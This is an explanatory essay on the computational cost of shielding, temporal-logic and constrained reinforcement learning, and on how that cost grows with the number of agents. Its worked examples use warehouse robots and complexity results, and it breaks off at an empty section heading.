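# The computational cost of shielding, temporal-logic and constrained reinforcement learning, and how it grows with the number of agents

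## What shields, temporal-logic methods and constrained learning compute

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. This is risky in physical systems, because the agent has to try actions before it knows what they do, and some actions break things. Safe reinforcement learning covers methods that keep an agent inside stated limits. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) sorts these methods into three kinds. Engineers can shape the reward so that unsafe actions earn little reward, add a separate cost that has to stay under a limit, or block unsafe actions when the agent tries to take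 them, which is called shielding. Related methods write the task and the limits as a formula of temporal logic and train the agent to satisfy it.

Shields, temporal-logic methods and constrained learning all require extra computation, and for some methods the amount can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Whether that growth explains why these methods are rare in settings where many agents interact depends on what each method computes, when it computes it, and what it guarantees.

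### States, actions and policies

The usual model of a decision problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives later rewards less weight. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)], is the total discounted reward the agent can expect to collect. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks only for the policy with the highest return.

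For example, suppose one robot works on a warehouse floor of ten by ten cells. At every step it moves north, south, east or west, or stays still, and it earns ten points for each parcel it delivers. This gives 100 states and five actions, with more states if the model also records whether the robot is carrying a parcel.

With a second robot on the floor, the next state depends on what both robots do. This kind of model is called a Markov game. Its joint state lists the position of every robot and its joint action lists one move per robot, so two robots have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint states and 5 × 5 = 25 joint actions. The robots collide in the 100 joint states where both are in the same cell. Five robots have ten billion joint states and 3,125 joint actions. If a single controller commands the whole team, the Markov game becomes an MDP over joint states and joint actions, and in principle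 any single-agent method applies to it.

### Shields

A shield removes or replaces unsafe actions, both during learning and afterwards in use. Engineers compute it from a model of the environment and a safety rule. The model can be much cruder than the full MDP. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) requires only a finite abstraction that covers everything the real environment might do. For the warehouse, the abstraction has to include the robots' positions and how they move, but it can leave out the parcels and the points.

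The rule is usually written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements about sequences of events. LTL adds a few operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) explains them: G φ holds if φ is true from now on, F φ if φ is true at some future moment, and φ U ψ if φ stays true until ψ happens. The warehouse rule, "never a collision", is written G ¬collision. Shields normally enforce safety properties, which are rules whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. "Eventually deliver the parcel" is not a safety property, because no finite delay proves that the parcel will never arrive.

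Alshiekh and colleagues first translate the rule into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the events of a run and records whether the rule still holds. They pair every state of the automaton with every state of the abstraction and treat the result as a safety game, in which a controller tries to avoid the bad states forever and the environment may do anything the abstraction permits. The algorithm that solves the game works backwards. In the version Könighofer and colleagues describe, it starts with the states that break the rule, adds every state from which the environment can force a move into that set whatever the controller does, and repeats this until the set stops growing. The remaining states form the winning region. From each of them, at least one action keeps the system inside the region however the environment responds, and the shield allows exactly these actions.

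The backward pass lets a shield block actions that could lead to failure several steps later. Suppose a cart with a human driver also uses the floor, and one aisle is a dead end a single cell wide. If a robot is at the far end of the aisle and the cart is at the mouth, they have not collided yet, but the driver can pin the robot against the wall. That state is therefore outside the winning region, and the shield must stop the robot from entering the aisle while the cart is close. Alshiekh and colleagues work through a similar case with a 100-litre water tank. Its valve must keep each setting for three seconds, and water may flow in at up to two litres a second while none flows out, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

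Engineers can place a shield before or after the agent's choice. A pre-shield, which Alshiekh and colleagues call preemptive, gives the agent a list of safe actions to pick from. This is easy if the learning algorithm has a version that accepts a list of forbidden actions, as several common ones do, and awkward otherwise. A post-shield lets the agent choose, then replaces the action with a safe one if it is unsafe. It fits any agent, even one that has finished training, but it complicates learning because the environment may carry out a different action from the one the agent proposed, and the designer must decide what reward to give the rejected action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider both a punishment and the reward that the substitute earned. With either option, the agent may still propose unsafe actions when training ends, so the shield has to stay on permanently. Each kind of shield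 is simple to convert into the other, as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains. The actions that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list for a pre-shield, and a pre-shield with a fixed way of picking substitutes is a post-shield.

With several robots, the danger often comes from the combination of moves. It may be safe for robot 1 to go east or for robot 2 to go west, but if both move at once they end up in the same cell. A central shield checks the joint action against the joint state, so it can forbid just that pair of moves. A local shield uses only what one robot observes. Since that doesn't include the other robot's choice, the shield has to forbid more moves or rely on an agreement about which robot gives way.

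A shield computed in this way guarantees that no violation occurs, from the first step of training onwards, whatever the environment does. It is also as permissive as possible, meaning that it leaves as much safe behaviour available as it can. It blocks an action only if, in the abstraction, a violation could follow that no later action could prevent. But both properties are guaranteed only within the model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that the shield will not protect against reaching a dangerous state that the model marks as harmless. The safety rule can also miss a danger. A shield computed from "never two robots in one cell" would let two robots collide head-on while swapping cells, because they are never in the same cell at the same time.

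Absolute safety is often unachievable. If every move carries a tiny chance of slipping into a neighbour, a worst-case shield may block almost everything, so engineers use shields that tolerate some probability of violation. The usual probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent could still stay within the bound by acting as safely as possible from then on, but this can let the agent exceed the bound over a whole run. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, in each of which action A is safe and action B fails with probability 0.1, while the chance of failure over the whole run must not exceed 0.1. A policy may therefore take B only once. The shield allows B at every step, however, and an agent that always takes it fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

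Heck and colleagues prove that, for a limit strictly between 0 and 1 on the probability of disaster, no general method can produce shields that keep every agent within the limit and also allow every safe policy. Their counterexample amounts to a coin toss that sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door to certain disaster, under a limit of 0.5. A policy that takes the bad door in only one room stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms exceeds it. A shield observes only the room the agent has entered, so it must either block some safe policy or allow an unsafe one. Heck and colleagues construct shields that keep every agent within the limit but block some safe policies.

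### Temporal-logic methods

A shield enforces only the safety rule and leaves the task to the reward. Temporal-logic learning expresses both the task and the rule in one formula. A warehouse robot's formula might be F(shelf ∧ F dock) ∧ G ¬collision, which means that the robot must get to the shelf, later get to the dock, and never collide. An automaton for this formula needs four states, for "shelf still to come", "dock still to come", "done" and "collided".

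The robot's current position does not show whether it has already been to the shelf, so the learner also needs the automaton's state. In the standard construction, set out by Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, each state of the combined model, the product MDP, is a pair of an environment state and an automaton state. When the robot moves, the environment state changes by the usual probabilities and the automaton state changes according to what has just happened. For two robots and the formula above, that gives up to 4 × 10,000 combined states. A program doesn't have to list them all, as Guo and colleagues note, because it can update the automaton state at each step of a run, but the learner still has to find good actions across the larger space. One common type of automaton can be doubly exponential in size, according to *Efficient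 Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026).

The remaining step is to turn the automaton into a reward, which is difficult. For tasks without an end, such as patrolling, a formula is satisfied if certain good transitions of the automaton keep happening for ever, however rarely. Hahn and colleagues compare a policy that guarantees a good transition every ten steps with one that can produce a good transition at every step but has a 50 per cent chance of never satisfying the formula. The first is better, but a learner that simply adds up rewards may choose the second. They show that an earlier scheme, which rewarded good transitions and penalised bad ones, could miss the best policy, and they replace it with one that provably finds it.

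The method outputs a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum probability. If the best achievable probability is 0.7, the optimal policy satisfies the formula with probability 0.7. The guarantee of optimality also doesn't cover the training period, when a collision is treated as a failed attempt.

### Constrained learning

A constrained MDP has a reward and one or more costs, and each cost has a limit. In the warehouse, the cost c could be 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise, with a limit d of 0.1 per run. The problem is to maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d, where J_c(π) is the expected total cost under the policy. Kushwaha and colleagues note that a linear program solves this exactly when the model is known and fairly small, and that the best policy may have to randomise between actions to reach the limit.

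When the model is large or unknown, most algorithms penalize violations of the constraint. A primal-dual method trains the agent on the reward r − λc, where c records collisions and λ is the penalty weight. The method raises λ when the policy's collisions, J_c, exceed the limit d and lowers it when they fall below, and the policy adapts to the new weight. The update is λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)), where α is the step size.

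Adding the constraints to the reward with fixed weights (Lagrange multipliers) gives an upper bound on what any policy can achieve under the constraints. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest such bound and the best achievable value. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) show that even when this gap is zero, the optimal weights need not produce the optimal policy. In their example, an agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a corridor between them. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, but no fixed weights reliably lead the agent to that policy. If one region gives a higher reward than the other, the agent never visits the region with the lower reward. If both regions and the corridor give the same reward, every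 policy earns the same total, including those that ignore a region. The paper's method instead keeps adjusting the weights while the agent is in use, which meets the requirements on average over the long run, though not at any given moment.

A limit on an average does not limit how many violations occur in a single run. An expected 0.1 collisions per run could mean one collision in every tenth run or ten collisions in every hundredth. For this reason, *RECREG* (2026) calls the approach often inappropriate for highly safety-critical domains. Protection is weaker still during learning, because the penalty for violations typically starts low and rises in response to them. *ProSh* (2025) states that such methods tend towards a safe policy but give no formal guarantee, either during training or for the final policy.

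Some methods combine these families. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) writes the rule as an automaton, adds the automaton's state to what the learner observes, and assigns a cost to each violation. On one simulated task, in which a robot pushes a box, this cut violations from 50 to 4 per cent of an unconstrained agent's, while the return fell from 69 to 55 per cent. Violations rose on three of the twelve tasks. If no violations are allowed, the method instead looks one step ahead in the automaton and switches to the next best action whenever the chosen one would break the rule. This simple shield guarantees safety only where a harmless action is always available.

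### Why a penalty in the reward promises less

Subtracting points for collisions is simpler than these methods, but it only sets how much reward offsets a collision and does not limit how often collisions happen. Suppose the penalty is 100 points, and a short cut past another robot carries a 1 per cent risk of a collision. The expected loss is one point. If the time saved is worth two points, the best policy takes the short cut, and a robot that has learned correctly still collides about once in every hundred trips.

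A larger penalty changes the rate, but someone has to find the right size. *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general by Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), illustrates the search with a network in which at least half the parameters had to be zero. Finding a suitable coefficient took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method needs one. The paper also gives a small problem that no coefficient solves. Below a critical value the constraint has no effect on the solution, and above it the solution satisfies the constraint by more than it needs to. Very large penalties also tend to make agents too cautious. When Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot on a nine-by-nine grid with large penalties and no shield, it never reached the shielded robot's reward. Whatever the size of the penalty, the agent typically learns about it by incurring it.

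### Four kinds of cost

"Cost" in this literature can mean computing time and memory before learning starts, samples and computing time during learning, the time each decision takes once the system is in use, or the human work of writing down the model and the rule. Shielding, temporal-logic methods and constrained learning differ considerably in how much of each they require.

| | Before learning | During learning | Each decision in use | Human work |
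|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | Solving the safety game | Ordinary learning, often with fewer samples | Looking up allowed actions | Model and rule |
| Temporal-logic method | Building the automaton | Learning on the combined state | Updating the automaton, applying the policy | Formula, and labels for the events in it |
| Constrained learning | Very little | Learning while the prices settle | Applying the policy | Cost function and limit |

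A claim that a method scales is hard to interpret without knowing which column it refers to. Alshiekh and colleagues computed shields for their grids and a simulated car in 0.6 to 2 seconds, but each of these problems had only one learning agent. Könighofer and colleagues write that current techniques can handle billions of states, but that real applications may need far more. With five robots, the ten-by-ten floor already has roughly billions of states.

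Computing a shield before training can make the training shorter. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this with a drone that learns to deliver packages while a second drone may try to ram it. With a shield, the learner never collided and reached a good policy in a fraction of the time it took without one. A shield that uses only the current state usually adds negligible time to each decision. The added time matters more for the probabilistic shields of Heck and colleagues that track the whole history of a run, because the computation for a single decision grows with the length of that history.

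Researchers can also replace some human modelling with data. Shields usually require someone to know the safety-relevant dynamics, a requirement that is "seldom met in practice" according to Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They estimate the transition probabilities from samples and compute a shield that is safe for every model consistent with the estimates, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. *ProSh* also avoids a hand-made model. It uses a learned estimate of future cost, so its guarantee during training depends on how accurate that estimate is.

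## Theory of computing a shield from a model

A program that solves a safety game takes a rule and a model as input, and either can make it slow. A complicated rule can produce a very large automaton, and a model with many agents has a very large number of joint states. If the agents see different things and cannot communicate, no program can solve the problem in general.

### The backward pass

Each state in the safety game's graph pairs a state of the rule's automaton with a state of the model. The rule "never a collision" needs only two automaton states, "no collision so far" and "collision". The graph leaves out probabilities. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) keeps a transition from s to s′ under action a whenever P(s′|s,a) is above zero, so a one-in-a-million transition counts as much as a likely one.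 A state of the graph is bad if its automaton state records a violation.

The backward pass repeats a single operation. For a set of states F, let Force(F) be the states from which the controller can make sure that the next state lies in F, whatever the environment does. The textbook algorithm, as *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* (2016) sets it out, starts with every state that is not bad and keeps discarding those from which the controller cannot stay inside:

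F₀ = all states that are not bad

Fₖ₊₁ = Fₖ ∩ Force(Fₖ)

The set can only shrink and the graph is finite, so eventually a pass discards nothing. The states that remain at this fixed point form the winning region W. If the starting state is not in W, no shield exists for this rule and model, and engineers have to relax the rule or find a more precise model. Otherwise, the shield allows action a in state s if every state that a can lead to from s is in W.

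The dead-end aisle shows how each pass builds on the last. Suppose the aisle has three cells, numbered from 1 at the mouth to 3 at the wall, and cell 0 is the floor cell just outside. Each turn, the robot moves one cell or waits, and then the driver of the cart does the same. The first pass discards the state with the robot in cell 3 and the cart in cell 2, because the cart can hit the robot this turn whatever the robot does. The second pass discards the states with the cart in cell 1 and the robot in cell 2 or 3, because the driver can either hit the robot at once or reach the state discarded in the first pass. The third discards every state with the cart in cell 0 and the robot in the aisle. The next three passes discard states with the cart farther out on the floor, and the seventh changes nothing. In the winning region, whenever the robot is k cells deep, the cart is at least k + 1 steps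 from cell 0, which gives the robot just enough time to get out. A robot in cell 0 may therefore enter the aisle only if the cart is at least three steps away.

A program can avoid scanning the whole graph on every pass by keeping a count, for each state, of the actions it has not yet ruled out. When it removes a state, it goes back along the transitions that lead there, rules out the actions that could cause them, and lowers the counts. It then removes any state whose count has reached zero. The program processes each transition only once, so the running time is linear in the size of the graph.

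The shield still needs a fallback in case the model is wrong and the system ends up outside W, where no action qualifies. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* suggests either a fixed action, such as braking or landing, or the least risky action.

### Shields that tolerate some risk

A probabilistic shield requires a similar calculation, but with probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which engineers choose a tolerated risk ε and a horizon of h steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. They need the horizon because small risks accumulate. An accident with a probability of 0.001 per step is 99 per cent likely to happen within 5,000 steps.

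Let x(s,h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching a bad state within h steps of s. It equals 1 if s is bad. If s is not bad, x(s,0) is 0, and for longer horizons

x(s,h) = minₐ Σ P(s′|s,a) · x(s′,h−1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The program fills in the values for one remaining step, then for two, and so on up to h. This is a dynamic program, a calculation that builds each answer from answers to shorter problems. The shield allows action a if the sum for that action is at most ε.

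Suppose a robot works near the edge of a loading platform on a wet floor. Whenever it moves, there is a 10 per cent chance that it slides one cell towards the edge instead. Let the horizon be three steps and ε be 0.015. In the last cell before the edge, every action carries a risk of at least 0.1, so the shield allows none of them and the cell lies outside the winning region. One cell further from the edge, moving away carries a risk of 0.01, because the robot falls only if it slides on both of the first two steps. Moving parallel to the edge carries a risk of 0.019, because the robot can also fall by sliding on the second and third steps. The shield therefore allows the move away and blocks the parallel one, while two cells further from the edge than the last cell it allows both.

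The computation time grows linearly with the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. But a joint action can have many outcomes, and if each of n robots may or may not slide, there are up to 2ⁿ next states to sum over. If exact values take too much computation, the shield can use upper bounds on the risk, which only make it stricter.

Software now automates much of this. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates a workflow on small grid worlds. One call writes out the environment as a model for PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic systems. A second step computes the risk of every state-action pair, and a third gives the learner the permitted actions at each time step. In one grid, where the agent sometimes slips towards lava, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 make it keep a minimum distance from the lava. The workflow removes most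 of the modelling work for such environments, but the program still has to evaluate every state-action pair.

### How large the graph becomes

On the ten-by-ten warehouse floor, n robots have 100ⁿ joint positions and 5ⁿ joint actions, which makes 500ⁿ state-action pairs. The last column of the table gives the memory needed to store one bit per pair, marking it "allowed" or "blocked".

| Robots | Joint positions | Joint actions | State-action pairs | Memory |
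|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 500 | 63 bytes |
| 2 | 10⁴ | 25 | 2.5 × 10⁵ | 31 kilobytes |
| 3 | 10⁶ | 125 | 1.25 × 10⁸ | 16 megabytes |
| 4 | 10⁸ | 625 | 6.25 × 10¹⁰ | 7.8 gigabytes |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 3,125 | 3.1 × 10¹³ | 3.9 terabytes |
| 6 | 10¹² | 15,625 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 2 petabytes |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a November 2025 review in Communications of the ACM, reports that current shielding can handle billions of states. By that measure, four robots are well within reach and five are at or just past the limit. However, the review counts only states, and a program that stores joint actions explicitly must already handle more than sixty billion state-action pairs for four robots. A machine with a thousand times the speed and memory could handle only one more robot.

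The computation needed to build a shield depends on the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues stress that leaving out details irrelevant to safety reduces this computation. However, the abstraction must keep every robot's position, because any two robots can collide.

Engineers can also describe the positions more coarsely, for example by dividing the floor into 25 blocks of four cells. Six robots then have 2.4 × 10⁸ joint positions and seven have about 6 × 10⁹, so the limit rises by roughly two robots. But the shield becomes less permissive, because it has to keep two robots out of the same block even when they would be in different cells.

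Another way to shrink the model is to record only the robots' positions relative to each other. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two robots that move left, move right or stay put in a corridor, where the abstraction records only the distance between them. In a row of six cells, this reduces 36 joint positions to 11 distances. When the robots are next to each other and one tries to move into the other's cell, the shield makes it stay put. The reduction gets proportionally smaller as robots are added. For n robots in that row, 6ⁿ − 5ⁿ patterns of distances remain, which for ten robots is 84 per cent of the number of joint positions. If the robots are interchangeable, the program can also ignore which robot is where. Ten robots on the warehouse floor then have about 4 × 10¹³ arrangements instead of 10²⁰,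 which is still far too many.

So the exponential growth that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues report for a central shield is hard to avoid by abstraction alone. Brorholt and colleagues state that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and adding agents is a common way of adding variables. Their example, a line of ten cars, has nineteen variables (ten speeds and nine distances), and a shield for a single machine with nineteen such variables would be just as hard to compute.

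### Compact descriptions

A graph with 10¹⁰ states is too large to write out by hand, so engineers describe each robot's position with seven bits and give rules for how the bits change. Five robots need only 35 bits. An algorithm that takes linear time in the size of the graph takes exponential time in the size of this description. This leaves open whether an algorithm that works directly on the description could be faster.

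No algorithm can quickly solve every safety game that is given as a compact description. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* states that deciding a safety game takes linear time if the input is the game's graph, but is EXPTIME-complete if the input is a compact description. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and its complete problems are the hardest in the class. Mathematicians have proved that these problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas many hardness results in computer science depend on unproved conjectures.

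These games are hard to solve because a game with n bits of state can simulate a long computation. An alternating Turing machine is a model of a computer in which two opponents take turns choosing the next step. With polynomial memory, such machines can solve exactly the problems in EXPTIME. *On the Complexity of Realizability for Safety LTL and Related Subfragments* (Arteche and Hermo, 2021) uses this equivalence for games described by short formulas. The game's bits store the machine's memory, and the moves of the controller and environment represent the opponents' choices. A fast algorithm for all such games would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in EXPTIME.

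Warehouse games don't much resemble the worst case, because robots in distant aisles hardly affect each other and the rules for moving north are the same everywhere. The theorem only rules out an algorithm that solves every compactly described game quickly, so methods that exploit this kind of structure could still do well on games that have it.

Symbolic methods are designed to exploit such structure by representing a set of states as a logical formula that is true for exactly its members. For example, a list of the even numbers from 0 to 65,534 has 32,768 entries, but the formula "the last of the sixteen bits is 0" has a single condition. To intersect two sets, the program joins their formulas with "and". Force also becomes an operation on formulas, so one pass can process billions of states together. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) reports that all the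 competing programs solved games in some form, and that most stored their formulas as binary decision diagrams.

A binary decision diagram tests one bit at a time in a fixed order and merges branches that lead to the same result. For a given order, each set has exactly one diagram, so the program can tell immediately whether a pass has changed anything. However, the diagram can grow too large to store. One example is the set of joint positions in which no two robots share a cell. If the diagram tests one robot's position after another, then before the last robot it needs a separate node for every set of cells that the other robots might occupy. For five robots there are 3.9 million such sets, far fewer than the 10¹⁰ joint positions. For ten robots there are 1.9 × 10¹², too many for an ordinary computer's memory.

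Reordering the bits may make the diagram much smaller, because the same formula can need a linear number of nodes in the best order and an exponential number in the worst. Finding an order within a fixed factor of the best is NP-complete, so programs use heuristics. Some functions need exponentially many nodes in every order. *Satisfiability-Based Methods for Reactive Synthesis from Safety Specifications* cites the example of a circuit that multiplies two n-bit numbers, whose diagram needs at least 2^(n/8) nodes.

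The same paper develops methods that use SAT solvers instead. These programs look for values that make a logical formula true, and they can handle industrial problems with millions of variables. In a safety game, however, Force requires the controller to have a suitable move for every move of the environment. This alternation makes each problem harder than those SAT solvers can solve directly.

It also makes it hard to split a game into parts. A program that only had to check whether a set of states can be reached could solve the problem for two smaller sets and combine the answers. The paper points out that this fails for Force, because the environment may decide which of the two sets comes next. Splitting up prohibitions can fail too. A robot between two carts may be able to avoid one by going left and the other by going right, but have no move that avoids both. Separate shields against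 each cart would then each find a safe action, but the combined shield would have none. Methods that divide a central shield into smaller ones have to deal with this problem.

### The cost of a complicated rule

The automaton built from the rule can also grow with the rule's length. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) gives the standard figures. Translating an LTL formula into an automaton can increase its size exponentially if the automaton is nondeterministic and doubly exponentially if it is deterministic. A shield needs a deterministic automaton, whose state depends only on what has already happened, because it has to decide which actions are safe before it knows how the run will continue. A nondeterministic automaton may guess the continuation. For safety rules, the usual way to make the automaton deterministic is to track the set of states it could be in.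 If the formula has length n and the nondeterministic automaton has 2ⁿ states, there are up to 2^(2ⁿ) such sets.

Few rules cause a doubly exponential blow-up, but some do. Suppose scanners read n-bit parcel codes, and one final check accepts a parcel only if its code has appeared earlier. The length of a formula for this rule grows roughly with n². A deterministic automaton has to record which of the 2ⁿ codes have appeared so far, and for ten-bit codes there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible sets. Restricting the rules to safety properties does not prevent the blow-up. *How Deterministic are Good-For-Games Automata?* (2017) notes that the example behind the doubly exponential lower bound is itself a safety property.

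The next question is how hard it is to find a controller for a given formula, or to determine that none exists. Often none exists, because a formula can be consistent even though no controller can guarantee that it holds. Arteche and Hermo compare two formulas in which the environment sets p and the controller sets q. The first requires q at each step to equal the value that p had one step earlier, which a controller can easily ensure. The second requires q to equal the value that p will have one step later, which no controller can ensure because the environment can see q and then set p to the opposite value.

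For full LTL this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, as Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in work from 1989 onwards, so the hardest cases take doubly exponential time in the length of the formula. Safety formulas are not clearly easier. Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *Complexity of Safety and coSafety Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic*, put the usual safety fragment in the same class. Arteche and Hermo had earlier argued that it was only EXPTIME-complete, and the two results conflict. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (Hausmann, Lehaut and Piterman, 2023) gives a method that allows any safety formula together with certain conditions about what must happen again and again. The method takes doubly exponential time in the length of the safety part and only singly exponential time in the rest.

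The complexity also depends on how engineers write the rule. Artale and colleagues find that the problem drops to EXPTIME-complete for rules of the form "at every moment, the past satisfies φ", such as "whenever a robot is in the aisle, it has asked for permission since its last exit". To track such a rule, a program needs only one bit for each part of the formula, which it updates at every step. Any safety property that LTL can express can be written in this form, but the formula may be much longer.

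Another way to cut the cost is to restrict what a specification can ask for. In Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1), a specification has a part that limits the possible moves, and a goal of the form

(GF e₁ ∧ … ∧ GF eₘ) → (GF s₁ ∧ … ∧ GF sₙ),

where GF p means that p is true again and again for ever. For example, if the driver keeps clearing the loading dock, then every robot must keep getting its turn there. According to *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025), an algorithm with three nested loops solves such games with only a quadratic number of steps like Force. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) adds that the restriction lowers the complexity from doubly to singly exponential in the number of propositions, the basic true-or-false statements in the specification, and to polynomial if that number is fixed. The price is generality, because many LTL formulas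 do not have this form.

GR(1) does little to limit how computation grows with the number of agents. Each robot adds propositions for its position, so the exponential growth that remains comes from the number of robots. *Parameterized Synthesis* (Jacobs and Bloem, 2014) describes a steep rise in running time and memory when synthesis programs of this kind produce a controller that shares a resource among more clients.

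For most shields, the size of the rule's automaton is a smaller problem than the size of the model. The automaton for "never a collision" has two states however many robots there are. The automaton grows with the number of robots if the rule requires a separate memory for each one. For example, if no robot may stay in the charging bay for more than ten steps, the automaton needs an eleven-value counter for each robot. With five robots, this multiplies the size of the graph by 11^5, or 161,051.

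### Agents that see different things

If each robot has a local shield instead of a central one, the program must find several controllers that together satisfy one rule, although none of them knows what the others have observed. This problem is called distributed synthesis. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that it is undecidable for LTL, even with two controllers that receive different inputs and cannot communicate. This means no program can determine, for every such problem, whether suitable controllers exist.

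Jacobs and Bloem retell the proof, which builds on the halting problem, the fact that no program can determine for every computation whether it will ever stop. Any computation can be described as a sequence of snapshots, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each of the two controllers has a private start button, which the environment presses from time to time, and must print a snapshot after each press. Its first printout must be snapshot 1. The numbers of presses on the two buttons never differ by more than one. Whenever the environment presses both buttons at once, the printouts must be identical if both controllers have had equally many presses, and if one has had one press more, its printout must be the snapshot that follows the other's.

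Neither controller can see the other's button, so neither can tell which comparison applies. To pass in every case, each must print snapshot k after press k, and so carry out the computation faithfully. If each controller must also eventually print a final snapshot, suitable controllers exist exactly if the computation stops, so a program that solved distributed synthesis would also solve the halting problem. A shield's rule would not require something to happen eventually, but the problem is still undecidable without such a requirement. If the rule is instead that a final snapshot must never appear, suitable controllers exist exactly if the computation runs for ever.

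The proof requires each controller to lack information that the other has. Bernd Finkbeiner and Sven Schewe found the exact boundary, which *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) describes. The problem is undecidable if two controllers each receive information from the environment that the other misses, and decidable otherwise. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) describes the decidable case in terms of a ranking. A procedure exists if the controllers can be ranked so that each can work out everything known to those below it. A fleet meets this condition if robot 1 receives all of robot 2's sensor data and robot 2 receives all of robot 3's, but not if each robot sees only its own aisle.

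Even when synthesis is undecidable, a method can be safe if every controller it finds is correct, though it may miss some that exist. Bounded synthesis, for example, fixes the number of states each controller may have, searches for a solution of that size, and tries a larger size if there is none. The search will eventually find suitable finite controllers if they exist, but it may run forever if they don't. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) also limits the search in advance, by considering only formulas up to a chosen depth as promises between robots.

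Restricting how agents communicate can sometimes even make the computation needed for synthesis independent of the number of agents. Jacobs and Bloem consider identical controllers in a ring that communicate only by passing a token to their neighbour. For certain kinds of rule, a controller that works in all rings up to a certain size (two to five members, depending on the rule) works in a ring of any size. The problem is still undecidable, and the result covers only identical agents and rules that do not use LTL's "next step" operator.

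The probabilistic counterpart is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share a reward and each acts on its own observations. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) studies how hard it is to find the best policies for a limited number of steps. For a single agent that sees the whole state, the problem is P-complete, so it can be solved in polynomial time. It is PSPACE-complete for a single agent with partial observations and NEXP-complete for two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems whose solutions may be exponentially long but can be checked in exponential time. NEXP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm and probably take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

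The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a floor of n by n cells can be tiled, given some types of square tile and rules about which types may lie next to each other. In the corresponding Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two cells at random and reveals one to each agent, bit by bit. Each agent then names a tile for its cell. The agents lose a point if they name different tiles for the same cell, mismatched tiles for adjacent cells, or the wrong tile for the top left corner. Because neither agent knows the other's cell, each needs an answer ready for every cell, and the two sets of answers must agree. The agents can be certain of losing no points only if a correct tiling exists. For a floor of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, the environment needs only 40 steps to choose the two cells, but each agent's policy has to specify a tile for each of more than a million cells.

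If the agents could tell each other their cells, they could pick two tiles that match. The difficulty comes entirely from the lack of communication and would remain even if the joint state space were small. The theorem is about reward, but the proof also applies to safety. The agents reach an expected reward of zero if and only if they never make a mistake, so it is just as hard to decide whether two agents with separate observations can avoid a bad state with certainty.

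NEXP-completeness, too, describes the hardest cases. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the problem remains NEXP-complete even if the agents only have to reach a goal and their combined observations reveal the full state. If, in addition, no agent's actions affect how the others move or what they observe, the problem becomes NP-complete, which is still hard but much less so. Warehouse robots that know only their own positions come close to this case if they never block or push one another, because their moves then interact only through the rule against collisions. Accepting a near-optimal policy also helps. Finding an exact optimum is undecidable when the number of steps is unlimited, but the method in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time.

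## Theory of learning under constraints and temporal-logic goals

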